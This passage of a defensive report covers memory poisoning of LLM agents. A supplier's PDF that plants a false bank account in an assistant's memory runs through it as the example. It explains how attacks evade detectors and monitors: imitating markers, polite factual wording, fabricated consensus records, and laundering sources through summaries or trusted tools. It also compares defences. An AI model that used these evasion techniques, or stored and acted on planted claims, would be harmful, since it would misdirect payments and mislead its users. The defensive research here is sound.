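The researchers also adapted their attack by searching again for a good template with the defence switched on. Against marking, the search found text that imitated the markers, which made it unclear where the untrusted part ended. The table shows write rates for false statements about the user, in per cent. Where two figures appear, the first is for the original attack and the second for the adapted one.

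| Defence | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Kimi K2.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4 | 99.8 | 64.2 | 88.6 | 95.0 | 96.2 |
| Simple hardening | 96.8 → 93.2 | 94.6 → 90.4 | 21.0 → 6.6 | 0 → 0 | 86.6 → 98.8 | 89.4 → 96.6 |
| Optimised hardening | 0 → 2.6 | 1.2 → 15.2 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 6.2 → 64.6 | 0.4 → 25.2 |
| Marking | 69.6 → 84.0 | 4.6 → 4.8 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 4.8 → 3.2 | 78.8 → 67.4 |
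| Simple hardening and marking | 16.0 → 26.4 | 1.8 → 2.6 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0.2 | 3.4 → 3.0 | 68.2 → 56.4 |

The best defence depends on the model. On Kimi, optimised hardening looked effective until the attack was adapted, while marking kept working. Optimised hardening also kept working on GPT-5.4, but marking failed there. None of the four defences protected DeepSeek well against the adapted attack. Attack success rates on Claude and Gemini stayed at or near zero, except on Claude with simple hardening. Rates were mostly lower when the attack's goal concerned an agent's actions, but the adapted attack still raised Kimi's rate from 2.5 to 37.5 per cent under optimised hardening. Developers therefore have to test a defence on the model their product uses, and test it again when the model changes.

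Even the zeros do not guarantee protection, because the researchers adapted the attack to the defence using a smaller model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and not Claude or Gemini. The adapted attack did worse than the original in several cells, which suggests that wording tuned on one model does not always work on another. An attacker who tuned the wording on Claude itself might do better.

To check that hardening did not block ordinary use, the researchers made 840 direct requests to remember something. The models called the memory tool in 839 cases, and the saved text matched the request in 95 per cent. However, none of these requests involved a document. Under the optimised rules, the clerk's assistant should not store the delivery times unless the clerk asks. If the clerk asks it to remember the main points of the PDF, the rules allow the assistant to save them and do not prevent it from saving the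 false account.

The optimised rules also tell the model not to mention an injection and to carry on with the user's question, so the clerk would get no warning about the file.

### Scanners and detectors

A document scanner examines a file before the assistant reads it. Pulipaka and colleagues used 20 templates to insert attacks at random points in 900 documents, then gave the documents to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They asked each model to say whether there was an attack and to quote the beginning and end of the planted passage. If the quotation is accurate, software can remove the passage and keep the rest of the file.

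The best model, Gemma-4-26B, flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the attacks and located 95.5 to 98.5 per cent. GPT-OSS-20B flagged 94 to 97 per cent but located only 64 to 75 per cent, so a company using it would often have to discard a whole file. No model raised a false alarm. However, the templates all contained explicit instructions, so the results don't show whether the models can detect a plain false statement like the one on page 9.

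Dash and colleagues tested four existing detectors on attacks with telltale wording (strong signals) and without it (weak signals). PromptArmor, the best of them, uses a general language model with 70 billion parameters as its guard. The researchers also retrained or adapted three of the detectors for memory poisoning. The table gives the percentage of attacks detected and of harmless inputs flagged.

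| Detector | All attacks | Strong signal | Weak signal | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 38.33 | 51.67 | 18.34 | 0.33 |
| DataFilter | 23.00 | 28.86 | 10.74 | 53.33 |
| CommandSans | 52.33 | 68.33 | 28.34 | 45.00 |
| PromptArmor | 67.67 | 84.44 | 42.50 | 1.00 |
| PIGuard, retrained | 47.67 | 48.33 | 46.66 | 5.33 |
| CommandSans, retrained | 61.00 | 72.78 | 43.33 | 8.67 |
| PromptArmor, adapted | 61.60 | 74.45 | 42.34 | 2.67 |

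DataFilter flagged harmless inputs more than twice as often as attacks, so in this test the inputs it flagged were less likely to be attacks than the inputs it didn't flag. Retraining helped PIGuard find weak-signal attacks but raised its false alarms sixteenfold. Every version of every detector missed more than half of the weak-signal attacks.

Torres and colleagues found that PromptArmor's detection of malicious emails depended heavily on tone. They tested it, running on a ChatGPT model, with two versions of their emails. It caught 85 per cent of those that gave orders but only 6 per cent of those that described false facts or made polite requests. DataFilter caught none of either version.

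A detector that reads only the wording cannot tell a false bank notice from a genuine one that uses the same words.

Activation probes use the model's internal state instead. As a model reads a document, each of its layers produces numbers called activations, and a probe is a small classifier trained to separate the activations for attacked documents from those for harmless ones. Pulipaka and colleagues trained probes on 125 documents, each in harmless and attacked versions. The best type of single-layer probe scored a random attacked document above a random harmless one 93 to 99 per cent of the time, depending on the model. Using a probe requires access to the model's internals, and the probes did not transfer to other models without a further alignment step. The attacks were again explicit instructions.

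### One malicious document in 10,000

A detector that raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of harmless documents sounds precise, but almost every document a company receives is harmless. Let p be the share of documents that are malicious, t the share of malicious documents that the detector catches, and f the share of harmless ones that it flags. The chance that a flagged document is malicious is

P(malicious | alarm) = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

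No study has measured p for ordinary business documents, so suppose that 1 in 10,000 is malicious. PromptArmor's rates are t = 0.6767 and f = 0.01. Among 10,000 documents, it would flag about 100 of the 9,999 harmless ones and have a 68 per cent chance of catching the malicious one, so only about 1 alarm in 150 would be real. If the attack had a weak signal, only about 1 in 240 would be.

At five minutes per alarm, a reviewer would spend more than eight hours on these files, and there would be roughly a one-in-three chance that the malicious document was not among them. For half of the alarms to be real, the detector could flag no more than about 1 in 15,000 harmless documents. Small tests cannot establish a rate that low. A detector that raised no false alarms on 900 harmless documents could still have a false-alarm rate of 0.3 per cent, or 30 per 10,000.

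Detectors can still be useful despite this calculation, because how much harm a false alarm does depends on what the system does next. If the system rejects the file, 100 suppliers have to send their files again. If it still answers the clerk's question but saves nothing from a flagged file, most users would hardly notice. A system can therefore tolerate many more false alarms when an alarm only switches off memory for that document.

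### Scoring each entry before it is saved

AM-Sentry, a defence by Torres and colleagues, screens each candidate entry before it is stored. It has three save policies of increasing strictness, called S1, S2 and S3, and an optional screen at recall. In S1, a language model decides whether the entry might be useful later.

In S2, the model gives the entry four scores between 0 and 1: usefulness for future tasks (u), reliability (r), origin (o) and type (t). Origin runs from 0 for an unknown source to 1 for the user. Type runs from 0 for a fact to 1 for an instruction. Ordinary software then calculates

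U = 0.6u + 0.4r

V = t(1 − o)

and saves the entry if U is above 0.4 and V is below 0.6. An instruction from an untrusted email, with an origin score of 0.2, gets V = 1 × 0.8 = 0.8, and the software rejects it. But the false account number is a fact, so t = 0 and V = 0 whatever its source. If the model considers it essential (u = 1) and completely unreliable (r = 0), U is still 0.6, and S2 saves it.

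S3 scores each entry on seven criteria, including whether it contradicts other entries and whether anyone could verify it. S3 can reject an entry on its score for potential harm alone. A changed bank account can redirect a payment, so a model that identified this risk would probably reject the false entry here, but it would also reject a genuine change of bank. If an entry passes, a second model receives the scores and details about the source, and checks for signs that an injection influenced the first model.

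The researchers tested the policies on their polite and descriptive emails. These were the hardest to detect, and undefended agents had nearly always stored them. S1 stopped few of them on most models, and S2 still let through at least 70 per cent on Gemini and GPT-5.4-mini. S3 cut the average write rate to 15 per cent on three models, but Llama 3.1 8B had difficulty with the format and let through 77 per cent.

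With the recall screen added to S3, the average end-to-end success rate was below 12 per cent on those three models and 20 per cent on Llama. These figures count only attacks that changed the agent's behaviour, so they are not directly comparable with the write rates. Performance on ordinary work fell only slightly. For agents built on A-Mem, the similarity of answers to the reference answers fell by 0.01 to 0.04 on most models.

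Torres and colleagues tested only emails and calendar invitations, chose the weights in the formulas by intuition, and used attackers who did not know about the defence. The tests of hardened prompts show how much an adapted attack can change a good result. An attacker could easily get around S2's formula by presenting an instruction as a fact.

### Comparing entries at recall

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A-MemGuard*, describe a defence that acts when the agent recalls its memories. A planted record may look harmless by itself, so the defence compares the conclusions that different records lead to. It works as follows:

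1. The system recalls several entries, four by default.
2. For each entry, a model explains how it would handle the request using that entry alone, and then reduces the explanation to a chain of things and relations.
3. The system gives each chain a score for how far it departs from the others, and drops the entries whose scores are too high.
4. It saves the rejected chains as "lessons" in a separate store. If the agent's final plan resembles one, the agent has to revise the plan.

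In tests on an agent that handles health records, attackers planted records directly in the store. Without a defence, the attack succeeded every time, and with A-MemGuard it succeeded in 6 to 36 per cent of cases. On a question-answering agent, A-MemGuard reduced the success rate by only 5 to 19 percentage points. The tests used two small, older models. Wei and colleagues describe the effect on normal work as minimal, but in one configuration the health-records agent's accuracy on harmless requests fell from 83 to 71 per cent.

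The comparison works better when the system recalls more entries. In one set-up, the attack succeeded in 42 per cent of cases with two recalled entries and 4 per cent with eight. This conflicts with the usual advice to recall fewer entries to keep unrelated planted ones out of the context.

The method also works only if most entries are honest. Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own*, exploited this by planting false records stating that earlier checks had validated the data, then adding more records that cited the first ones as precedent. The false records became the consensus. On the health-records agent, the attack succeeded in all 50 trials with each of three models, with or without A-MemGuard. The attack was weaker in two other settings, where the agent could see competing evidence such as product listings. In those settings, A-MemGuard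 lowered the attack's success rate by 6 to 10 percentage points.

These attackers could write to the store repeatedly, which the fraudster cannot do. But the assistant's own records of payments into account 4471 could create the same majority.

Facts pose a further difficulty because a store may contain only one or two entries on a subject. The adaptation of A-MemGuard in *MemForm* skips the comparison when there is only one record. If one entry gives 8820 and another gives 4471, neither value has a majority. Torres and colleagues consider the approach inapplicable to stores of facts, because facts offer no lines of reasoning to compare.

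Karamchandani and colleagues also built a filter, SENTINEL, which screens records before they are stored. Its main component looks for features of forged records, such as claims of a perfect history or references to more earlier runs than the store contains. It stopped every attack on the health-records agent and flagged none of 326 harmless records. However, some of its phrase lists came from the attack's templates, and it gave little protection against an attacker who knew the patterns and paraphrased.

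In *MemShield*, Deshmukh and Das look for coordinated attacks in the entries' metadata as well as their content. This could expose an attacker who controls several accounts, but a single false line in one PDF would show no coordination.

### What screening costs when nobody attacks

Nearly everything these filters check is harmless, so *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) measured the side effects of four simple defences when there was no attack. The test used Mem0 with a small Gemini model and parts of five long LoCoMo conversations. Bhowmik ran each condition three times, with 750 messages and 255 questions per run.

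| Defence | How it works | What it blocked | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern filter | searches messages for eight kinds of injection phrase | nothing | 0% |
| Provenance check | blocks messages that do not come from the user | nothing | 0% |
| Anomaly check | a model judges each message before storage | 0.4% of messages | 1.5% |
| Recall filter | a model judges each recalled entry | 2.2% of judgements | 3.0% |
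| All four together | | 0.4% of messages, 1.3% of recall judgements | 4.5% |

No defence measurably reduced the accuracy of the answers. The margins of error ranged from 2.4 to 4.6 percentage points, so the study could have missed a small loss. Accuracy was 4.7 points higher with the anomaly check, but Bhowmik does not count this as a benefit. Blocking one message changes what the memory writer extracts from later ones, and accuracy in one conversation shifted by 9 points even though the defence had blocked nothing.

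The recall filter interfered more than the accuracy figures suggest. It withheld at least one entry from 14.9 per cent of questions. An audit of 50 withheld entries found a good reason for withholding only two. Of the other 48, 26 were relevant to the question, though withholding them turned a right answer into a wrong one only three times. A clerk might not notice a missing delivery time until it was needed.

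The filter saw each entry without the question or the original message, so it had little information to judge by. It also judged an entry again at every recall, and dropped each rejected entry 2.4 times on average. Bhowmik suggests giving the filter the question and the original message, which would use more tokens and has not been tested. Filtering at recall was associated with more frequent blocking in the study, but the anomaly check and the recall filter also used different prompts and inputs.

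An earlier version of the study reported that the recall filter reduced accuracy by 4.4 points. In that version, different models produced the answers with and without the filter. A later comparison attributed 2.9 of the 4.4 points to the change of model. A company that measures how a filter affects accuracy should therefore use the same model with and without it.

The provenance check blocked zero messages because it blocks only those from sources other than the user. Messages in LoCoMo have no field for their origin, and the test software treated every one as coming from the user. With the clerk's PDF, the check would block all 12 pages, including the delivery terms as well as the false account.

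## Recording where an entry came from and limiting what it may do

A system can store both the delivery terms and the false account from the clerk's PDF instead of blocking the whole file. It can record that both came from a supplier's document and limit what the assistant may do based on them. The assistant could then tell the clerk about the new account but could not pay into it without further confirmation.

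Limits based on where an entry came from can apply even when nobody has recognised the entry as false. Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, added 360 plainly worded false memories to a benchmark store, where they made up 1.2 per cent of the content. Answer accuracy fell from 85 to 30 per cent. A screening pipeline that had caught 83 per cent of indirect injections in another test stopped none of the 360.

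### Which fields to record, and who sets them

*MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) and *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) propose similar records for each memory entry. The table combines and simplifies them.

| Field | Value for the false line | Who or what sets it |
|---|---|---|
| Text | "According to the supplier's PDF, payments go to account 4471." | the memory writer |
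| Channel | file upload | the software that received the file |
| Origin label | untrusted | a fixed rule for that channel |
| Source | a hash of the PDF (a short code that changes if the file changes) | the software |
| Parents | the passages and entries in context when the writer composed the text | the software |
| Time and writer | 3 March, the assistant | the software |
| Confirmations | none | a trusted system or the approval screen |

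The memory writer sets only an entry's text, because the text is the one field an attacker can influence. In Xu and colleagues' system, the words "user-confirmed" in an entry have no effect unless the software has separately recorded a confirmation. In *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, Singh (2026) tested what happens when a model infers reliability from wording instead. On a scale from 0 to 1, confidently worded false claims scored 0.96 and hedged ones 0.25. Singh wrote the claims and built the scorer, so the test shows that an attacker can exploit such a signal but doesn't measure how often this works on real products.

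The software also needs to record the channel carefully. The clerk's typed request and the attached PDF arrive in the same message, but only the request is the clerk's own text. If the software labelled the whole message as coming from the user, the fraudster's line would have the clerk's authority.

An origin label records how an entry arrived, not whether it is true, and Karunanidhi stresses that an untrusted entry may be accurate and a trusted one wrong. In Karunanidhi's system, a program may give an entry it writes a lower trust level than its own but never a higher one.

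Ouyang and Hou also have the writer sign each entry cryptographically. The software adds the signature to a log that nobody can alter unnoticed, which exposes entries that someone has forged or edited later. But as *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) points out, a tamper-evident format shows whether an entry has changed, not whether its content is harmful. For example, the clerk's assistant would give the false account number a valid signature.

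### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control is an older technique from computer security. Software labels each piece of data, carries the labels along as a program combines the data, and checks them before a sensitive operation. A confidentiality label states who may see the data. An integrity label states how far the system may rely on it, and the result of any operation gets the lowest integrity of its inputs:

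label(result) = min(label(input₁), …, label(inputₙ))

Suppose trusted data is labeled 1 and untrusted data is labeled 0. A summary that combines the clerk's request (1) with the PDF (0) is then labeled 0. A payment policy might require the account number to be labeled 1. This check works however the attacker words the document, because it doesn't depend on the text. Microsoft's *information flow control moving toward secure autonomous agents* explains why agents need such checks with the rule of thumb that an injection or a model error can trigger anything that a user's prompt can.

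CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) applies the idea with two models, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes. A planning model sees only the user's request and writes a plan in restricted Python, with steps such as reading the invoice, looking up the supplier's account and preparing the payment. A quarantined model reads the untrusted documents and extracts values from them, but cannot give the planner instructions. An interpreter runs the plan and tags every value with its sources and permitted readers. Before each tool call, a policy checks the tags. The policy could allow the amount to come from the invoice but require the account number to come from the company's supplier register.

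*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) compares CaMeL with a sandbox. A sandbox that permits email cannot stop an agent from putting sensitive data into a plausible message, whereas CaMeL can check where the data in that message came from. However, CaMeL's Python plans are hard to analyse before they run, which weakens the guarantees a company can establish in advance.

Once a planner has read an untrusted document, the whole conversation becomes untrusted, and the policy may block tools the user needs later. To avoid this, Fides, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), puts a tool result into a variable whenever reading it would make the conversation's label more restrictive. The planner can pass the variable to other tools without reading it, or ask a question about its contents and get an answer in a restricted form. The clerk's assistant could handle the PDF this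 way and still prepare a payment in the same conversation. Microsoft added Fides to its Agent Framework for developers in May 2026, according to the company's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026).

CaMeL and Fides track labels within one session. If the assistant saves a value to an ordinary memory store, the next session receives it as plain text without its label.

### Three ways to launder a source

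Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, identifies three ways in which an untrusted claim can lose its origin.

| Route | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The system's own summary | the agent rewrites the claim as its own note | the assistant stores "The supplier's bank account is 4471" |
| Echo by a trusted tool | a tool the agent trusts reads the claim and returns it | an internal search tool finds the PDF and reports 4471 |
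| Manufactured agreement | the attacker plants the claim in several places | the PDF, an email and a web page all give 4471 |

Laundering can be almost universal even where attacks seem rare. Xu and colleagues had a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, turn records of agent tasks into memories. It presented outside content as the user's own history or working practice in 99 per cent of malicious cases, but only 8 per cent led to an unauthorised action. A tester who counted only those actions would miss how many stored memories gave outside content false authority.

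Keeping the source in the wording of the entry did not stop attacks. In another test with the same model, attacks succeeded in 87 per cent of cases with an ordinary memory writer, and in 97 per cent when researchers told the writer to preserve signs of the source but put no check on actions. Naming the supplier in an entry helps the clerk judge an answer, but software has to enforce the limit on payments.

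### MemLineage: labels across sessions

Ouyang and Hou's system, MemLineage, keeps a graph of which entries contributed to each new one. It uses four trust levels, from 0 for trusted to 3 for external, so a higher number means less trust. A new entry c takes the worst level among the parents that strongly influenced it:

trust(c) = max { trust(p) : p is a parent of c and w(p, c) > τ }

Here w(p, c) is the estimated influence of parent p, between 0 and 1, and τ is a threshold. Suppose the clerk's request has level 0 and influence 0.8, the PDF has level 3 and influence 0.9, and τ is 0.3. The summary then gets level 3, although the assistant wrote it.

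The system can estimate influence in three ways. It can count everything in the context window as a full influence, ask a second model for a score, or measure how strongly the first model attended to each parent. The scores can decline over a series of rewrites. Ouyang and Hou simulated a judge whose score at step k is 0.9 × 0.7ᵏ⁻¹, which gives 0.90, 0.63, 0.44, 0.31 and 0.22. With the threshold τ at 0.3, the fifth rewrite has no strong parent. MemLineage treats such entries as trusted by default, so the supplier's claim would count as trusted. A lower threshold prevents this but labels more harmless entries as untrusted.

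Before a sensitive action, MemLineage checks each important parameter separately. For example, the recipient of a transfer may come from a trusted bill or a new request from the user, but not from an external to-do item. If the agent proposes an unauthorised recipient and a trusted source supplies another, the software can use the trusted one instead and continue. In the clerk's case, it would replace 4471 with 8820.

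Ouyang and Hou compared the parameter check with a cruder rule that blocks a sensitive action whenever the context contains untrusted text. In 13 scripted cases that mixed trusted evidence with the attacker's values, the agent completed none of the intended actions under the cruder rule. The parameter check blocked the attacker's values in all 13 cases and let the agent complete nine of the intended actions. In six banking tasks with a live model set to trust tool output, the attack succeeded every time without a defence or with signatures alone, and never with MemLineage. These tests are small, but they cover a routine situation in an accounts department, where an untrusted document and a genuine bill are open together.

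A graph of influences does not show that an action was justified. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *From Agent Traces to Trust* that a false memory can cause an action without justifying it. Louck's design therefore requires positive confirmation.

### Louck's rules for consequential actions

Louck puts a monitor, a piece of software outside the model, between the agent and its memory and tools. It works in four steps:

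1. When an entry is written, the monitor fixes its origin from the channel. Text from the user or a trusted tool may authorise actions, the agent's own notes may only inform it, and untrusted content may authorise nothing.
2. Everything derived from an entry inherits its restrictions. A summary of the PDF stays untrusted, and so does the output of a trusted tool that received the PDF as input.
3. Before a consequential action, such as a payment, a changed setting or the sending of data, the monitor looks at the value that matters most, here the account number. If an untrusted entry lies behind that value, the action needs either two independent trusted confirmations of the same value or fresh approval from the user.
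4. The monitor adds each write and decision to a tamper-evident log.

The user's approval works only once and covers a particular tool, value and amount, so the agent cannot reuse it for another payment or change the account afterwards.

These rules block each laundering route. Rewriting the PDF's content does not help the fraudster, because a summary inherits the PDF's label, as does any tool output that repeats it. Three planted documents that agree do not count as confirmation, since none comes from a trusted source. A line in the PDF stating that the bank has verified the new account does not count either, for the same reason.

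### Three theorems and a small model

Louck calls a defence malleable if laundering can raise the authority it gives an entry. If D(x) is the authority that defence D gives to entry x, and L(x) is the entry after laundering, D is malleable when some x and L satisfy

D(L(x)) > D(x)

Louck then states three theorems:

- **Insufficiency:** a defence that decides from an entry's content, or from a derivation link that laundering can remove, is malleable and permits an unauthorised action.
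- **Necessity:** if the monitor does not fix the origin at write time, an unauthorised action becomes possible.
- **Sufficiency:** if the monitor fixes the origin and demands independent confirmations or fresh approval, no unauthorised action is possible.

All three theorems concern a small formal model with three memory slots, at most two sessions and a threshold of two confirmations. A program called a model checker explored every state the model could reach. For the first theorem, it found a short counterexample in which the attacker writes untrusted content and the agent paraphrases it, then acts. For the third, it found no violation in any of the 3,270 reachable states.

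The results are narrower than their names suggest. The necessity theorem shows that this model fails when the write-time rule is off, but it does not rule out other mechanisms that could replace the rule. The sufficiency theorem is close to true by construction, because the condition for acting is the same as the security condition. Checking it is still useful because an exhaustive search can reveal an overlooked path around the rule. Louck also verified that single steps preserve security from every state that meets a general condition, and argued by hand that this does not depend on the number of slots or sessions. There is not yet a fully machine-checked proof for stores of any size.

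### Tests on eight models

Louck's benchmark covers 12 fields of work, including finance and healthcare, and eight models from six companies. The table shows the percentage of runs in which the agent carried out the attacker's action and the percentage of legitimate actions each defence allowed.

| Defence | Direct attack | Laundered attack | Legitimate action with confirmations | Legitimate action without them |
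|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84 | 68 | 100 | 100 |
| Trust based on content | 0 | 68 | 100 | 100 |
| Derivation links | 0 | 47 | 100 | 0 |
| Single-session flow control | 84 | 68 | 100 | 100 |
| Louck's monitor | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

Louck does not consider the last column a flaw, because an action that rests only on an untrusted source should wait for the user. Confirmations make outside information usable. In a related study, the monitor still stopped every attack without the route through confirmations, but task success fell from 96 to 77 per cent.

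The comparison favours Louck's design in some respects. Louck built a representative of each class of rival instead of running the original systems. The single-session defence assumes that memory is clean, so it necessarily performs the same as no defence once memory contains an attack. This result does not show that CaMeL fails at its own task.

The version with derivation links assumes that a summary loses its link to the source and is then trusted. MemLineage keeps that link if it treats everything in context as an influence on the summary. Louck also tried a stricter version that blocks entries of unclear origin. It prevented laundering through summaries, but laundering through tool echoes still succeeded in 74 per cent of runs. It also blocked every legitimate action of unclear origin.

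The two designs also share a difficulty, since Louck's monitor has to identify which passages a summary draws on before it can apply their label to it. If the clerk's assistant writes a note while the PDF is in context, the safe choice is to label the note untrusted even if it is about something else.

Louck also connected the monitor to Mem0, whose memory writer rewrites what it stores. The attack succeeded in 50 per cent of runs without the monitor and in none of 96 with it, while 95 of 96 legitimate actions went through in both cases. The labels survived because the monitor kept them in its own record, which Mem0 could not rewrite.

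### When the assumptions fail

Every guarantee depends on correct channel labels. The pre-filled prompts that Microsoft found, for example, would wrongly get the user's label. Xu and colleagues measured the effect of bad records on their gate. When 10 per cent of confirmations were forged, about 9 per cent of attacks succeeded. When the software listed 10 per cent of risky actions as less risky than they were, 11 per cent succeeded. Missing source records were safer, because the gate treated them as untrusted. With 20 per cent missing, no attacks succeeded, but 19 per cent of confirmed legitimate actions failed.

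The confirmers also have to be independent. Louck tested this by letting an attacker take over trusted sources:

| Sources under the attacker's control | Confirmations required | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| one | 2 | 0% |
| two independent ones | 2 | 67% |
| two with a shared origin, counted separately | 2 | 67% |
| two with a shared origin, counted as one | 2 | 0% |
| two independent ones | 3 | 0% |

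In an accounts department, shared origins are easy to overlook. If a colleague believes the PDF and enters 4471 in the supplier register, the payment system may copy the number from there. Both systems would then show the false account number, although nobody had broken into either. The monitor can count them as one source only if somebody has recorded that the payment system depends on the register.

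The monitor may also fail to identify which entry the agent used. It can read the account number in a payment request exactly, but it also has to connect that number with the PDF. One of Louck's supporting studies did this by matching text, which an attacker could evade by disguising or splitting the number. Louck suggests attaching tags to the values themselves, as CaMeL does.

The guarantee does not cover biased answers. Louck reports that false memories still often influenced answers under every defence tested, including the monitor. If the clerk asks for the supplier's account, gets 4471 and types it into the bank's website, the monitor has no payment to check. Catching the false number then depends on the assistant showing its source next to it and the clerk noticing.

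### Capping trust by source

Singh limits what the system believes instead of what it may do. The memory holds a probability for each possible value, such as 8820 or 4471, and every new statement shifts the probabilities according to its reliability:

r = min(trust in the source, confidence of the wording)

Confident wording therefore cannot raise a claim above the limit for its source. With two possible accounts, a statement multiplies the odds of the account it names by r/(1 − r). Suppose the two accounts start equally likely and four trusted statements with r = 0.9 support 8820. The odds in favour of 8820 are then 9⁴, or 6,561 to 1. If the PDF has a limit of 0.2, each copy of its claim multiplies the odds of 4471 by 0.25, so repetition makes 4471 less likely. With a limit of 0.5, a copy has no effect. With a limit of 0.55, each copy multiplies the odds by about 1.22, and 50 copies multiply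 them by about 23,000, enough to outweigh the four trusted statements.

Singh's simulations show the same pattern. With a limit of 0.2, as many as 50 false statements never overturned four true ones, whereas a simple majority rule had failed by ten. The defence failed once trust in the attacker's channel rose above about 0.55. It also failed completely when a trusted tool repeated the false claim and the system gave the claim the tool's trust level. Tracing the claim back to its origin restored the protection in the simulation, but Singh did not build a tracker for real use.

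The cap also suppresses true corrections. When Singh sent accurate corrections through a channel with a limit of 0.3, accuracy fell from 100 to 54 per cent on average. This happens because, below a limit of 0.5, the formula treats a source's statement as evidence that the statement is false. If a supplier had changed banks, each message it sent about the change would make the system more certain of the old account. Louck's rules avoid this by letting an untrusted claim stay in the store without counting for or against anything until someone confirms it.

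### The clerk's payment

Under Louck's rules, all of the PDF's contents can enter the store with an untrusted label. Three weeks later, the clerk asks the assistant to pay the invoice. The search returns the claim about 4471 and the entry with 8820, which came from the supplier register. If the model proposes a payment to 4471, the monitor stops the payment because the number comes from an untrusted entry, no trusted source confirms it, and the clerk has not approved it.

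The assistant can still tell the clerk that a PDF of 3 March names a new account while the register lists 8820, and suggest phoning the supplier on a number the company already had. If the change is genuine, a colleague updates the register, which then provides one confirmation. The payment also needs either a second confirmation from an independent source, such as the bank, or the clerk's approval.

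The delivery terms need less protection. The assistant can quote them with their source and use them to suggest an order date. Xu and colleagues formalise this by requiring more authority for riskier actions. In their scheme, reading and answering can draw on external content, while navigation needs support from the user's own history. Purchases, password changes and other actions with outside effects need a recorded confirmation.

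### Labels that are too broad

A system that is too cautious about outside content can make most of its memory useless. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding* warns that treating everything derived from such content as untrusted could prevent much of an agent's useful work. *AgentKernel* (2026) describes how using one label for a whole session causes this problem, because a single untrusted item and a single secret make the entire session both untrusted and secret. AgentKernel therefore labels each entry separately.

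Even accurate labels do harm if the search uses them badly. Karunanidhi's system ranks entries by a weighted sum of similarity and trust. With the original weights, 0.60 for similarity and 0.15 for trust, a trusted entry could make up for a similarity disadvantage of at most

0.15 × 0.7 / 0.60 = 0.175

where 0.7 is the difference in trust score between the user's own conversation and untrusted content. The false entries were closer to the questions by 0.32, so the trust term had almost no effect. With weights of 0.45 and 0.35 the margin rose to 0.544, and accuracy under attack improved from 30 to 47.5 per cent.

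Karunanidhi then tested the new weights without an attack, on a store where the entries containing the answers were labelled untrusted. Accuracy fell from 86 to 4 per cent because the search returned none of those entries. It would miss the clerk's delivery terms for the same reason. Karunanidhi proposes limiting how much of the recalled text may be untrusted, which would still allow some, but has not built this. For the clerk, it makes more sense to recall the entry with its label and apply the restriction when the assistant tries to pay.

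### Approvals people will read

Each of these designs eventually asks the user to decide doubtful cases. Xu and colleagues did not measure whether people tire of confirming, and Louck notes that nobody knows how often real companies have two independent sources for a routine action. Suppose the clerk handles 400 payments a month. If the system asks for confirmation only when a supplier's document is the sole support for an account, and that happens in 2 per cent of payments, the clerk gets eight requests a month. If it asks whenever an untrusted document is in context, the clerk gets a request for every invoice and after a few weeks will probably approve them without reading.

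Riskier actions can require more confirmation. Louck recommends two confirmations for routine, reversible actions and three or more for large payments or changes to access rights, with the user's approval for the most serious. A company could also allow payments to accounts already in the register without confirmation and require it only when an account changes.

The request should come from the payment software, not from the chat. In Rehberger's attack on Gemini, a "yes" to a harmless offer counted as consent to something else. A useful request would show the old account, the new one and the amount, and would state that the only source is a supplier's PDF. The clerk can still be fooled, especially if the fraudster has also emailed or phoned beforehand. Xu and colleagues' guarantee does not cover such deception.

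## Testing the pipeline and cleaning up after a bad entry

Researchers have mostly tested filters, labels and approvals one at a time, on models and documents they chose themselves. A company that combines them has to test the whole path from an uploaded file to a later payment. It should run these tests on a copy of its own product that cannot send real money.

### A test in six steps

1. Choose document types the company really receives and goals an attacker might really have. For the clerk's department, these are supplier PDFs, contracts and emails, with goals such as a changed account number, a false phone number for confirming bank details, or a skipped second approval.
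2. Plant the content in several wordings, including plain false statements, and upload the files the way suppliers' files normally arrive, so that the test includes the parser. The store should already contain ordinary entries. Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, point out that the high success rates reported for the MINJA attack came from idealised conditions. They found it much weaker when the store already held legitimate entries.
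3. Inspect the store by comparing copies from before and after the session. The comparison should cover older entries too, because the memory writer may have changed them. In MemoryDojo, Yang and colleagues sort what they find into exact copies, rewritten versions that keep the meaning, and fragments. Reporting these separately shows how much of a high write rate consists of fragments.
4. Run later sessions without the document, some related to the planted entry and some not. Start each from the same saved copy of the store, so that one session cannot influence the next, and run the same requests on the copy from before the upload as a control. Then do a longer run without resetting the store, to see whether the entry spreads.
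5. Repeat the test with attacks adapted to the defence. The tester revises the wording on one set of documents while the defence is on, then measures the success rate on another set.
6. Repeat it with harmless documents, including a genuine notice of a change of bank. Lin and colleagues propose setting a minimum score for useful work in advance, higher than the assistant's score with memory switched off. Otherwise, an assistant that stored nothing would pass.

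The company should repeat the test whenever the model, the parser or the memory system changes.

### Why the store and later behaviour both need checking

| Planted content in the store | Later sessions | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| not found | normal | the attempt failed, as far as these sessions show |
| found | normal | the entry may still take effect on another request or with another model |
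| found | follow the attacker's goal | the attack works from end to end |
| not found | follow the attacker's goal | the content is somewhere the tester did not look, or the agent would have acted this way anyway |

The control sessions help to separate the two explanations in the last row.

A researcher at the University of Regina and Hadis Karimipour of the University of Calgary studied the delay between planting a bad entry and its effect. They examined 2,614 simulated attack trajectories, each a sequence of steps taken by an agent with memory. The study covered four types of attack: chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoor triggering and slow drift. It appeared in the journal IEEE Access, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты научились скрывать атаку в собственной памяти* (2026).

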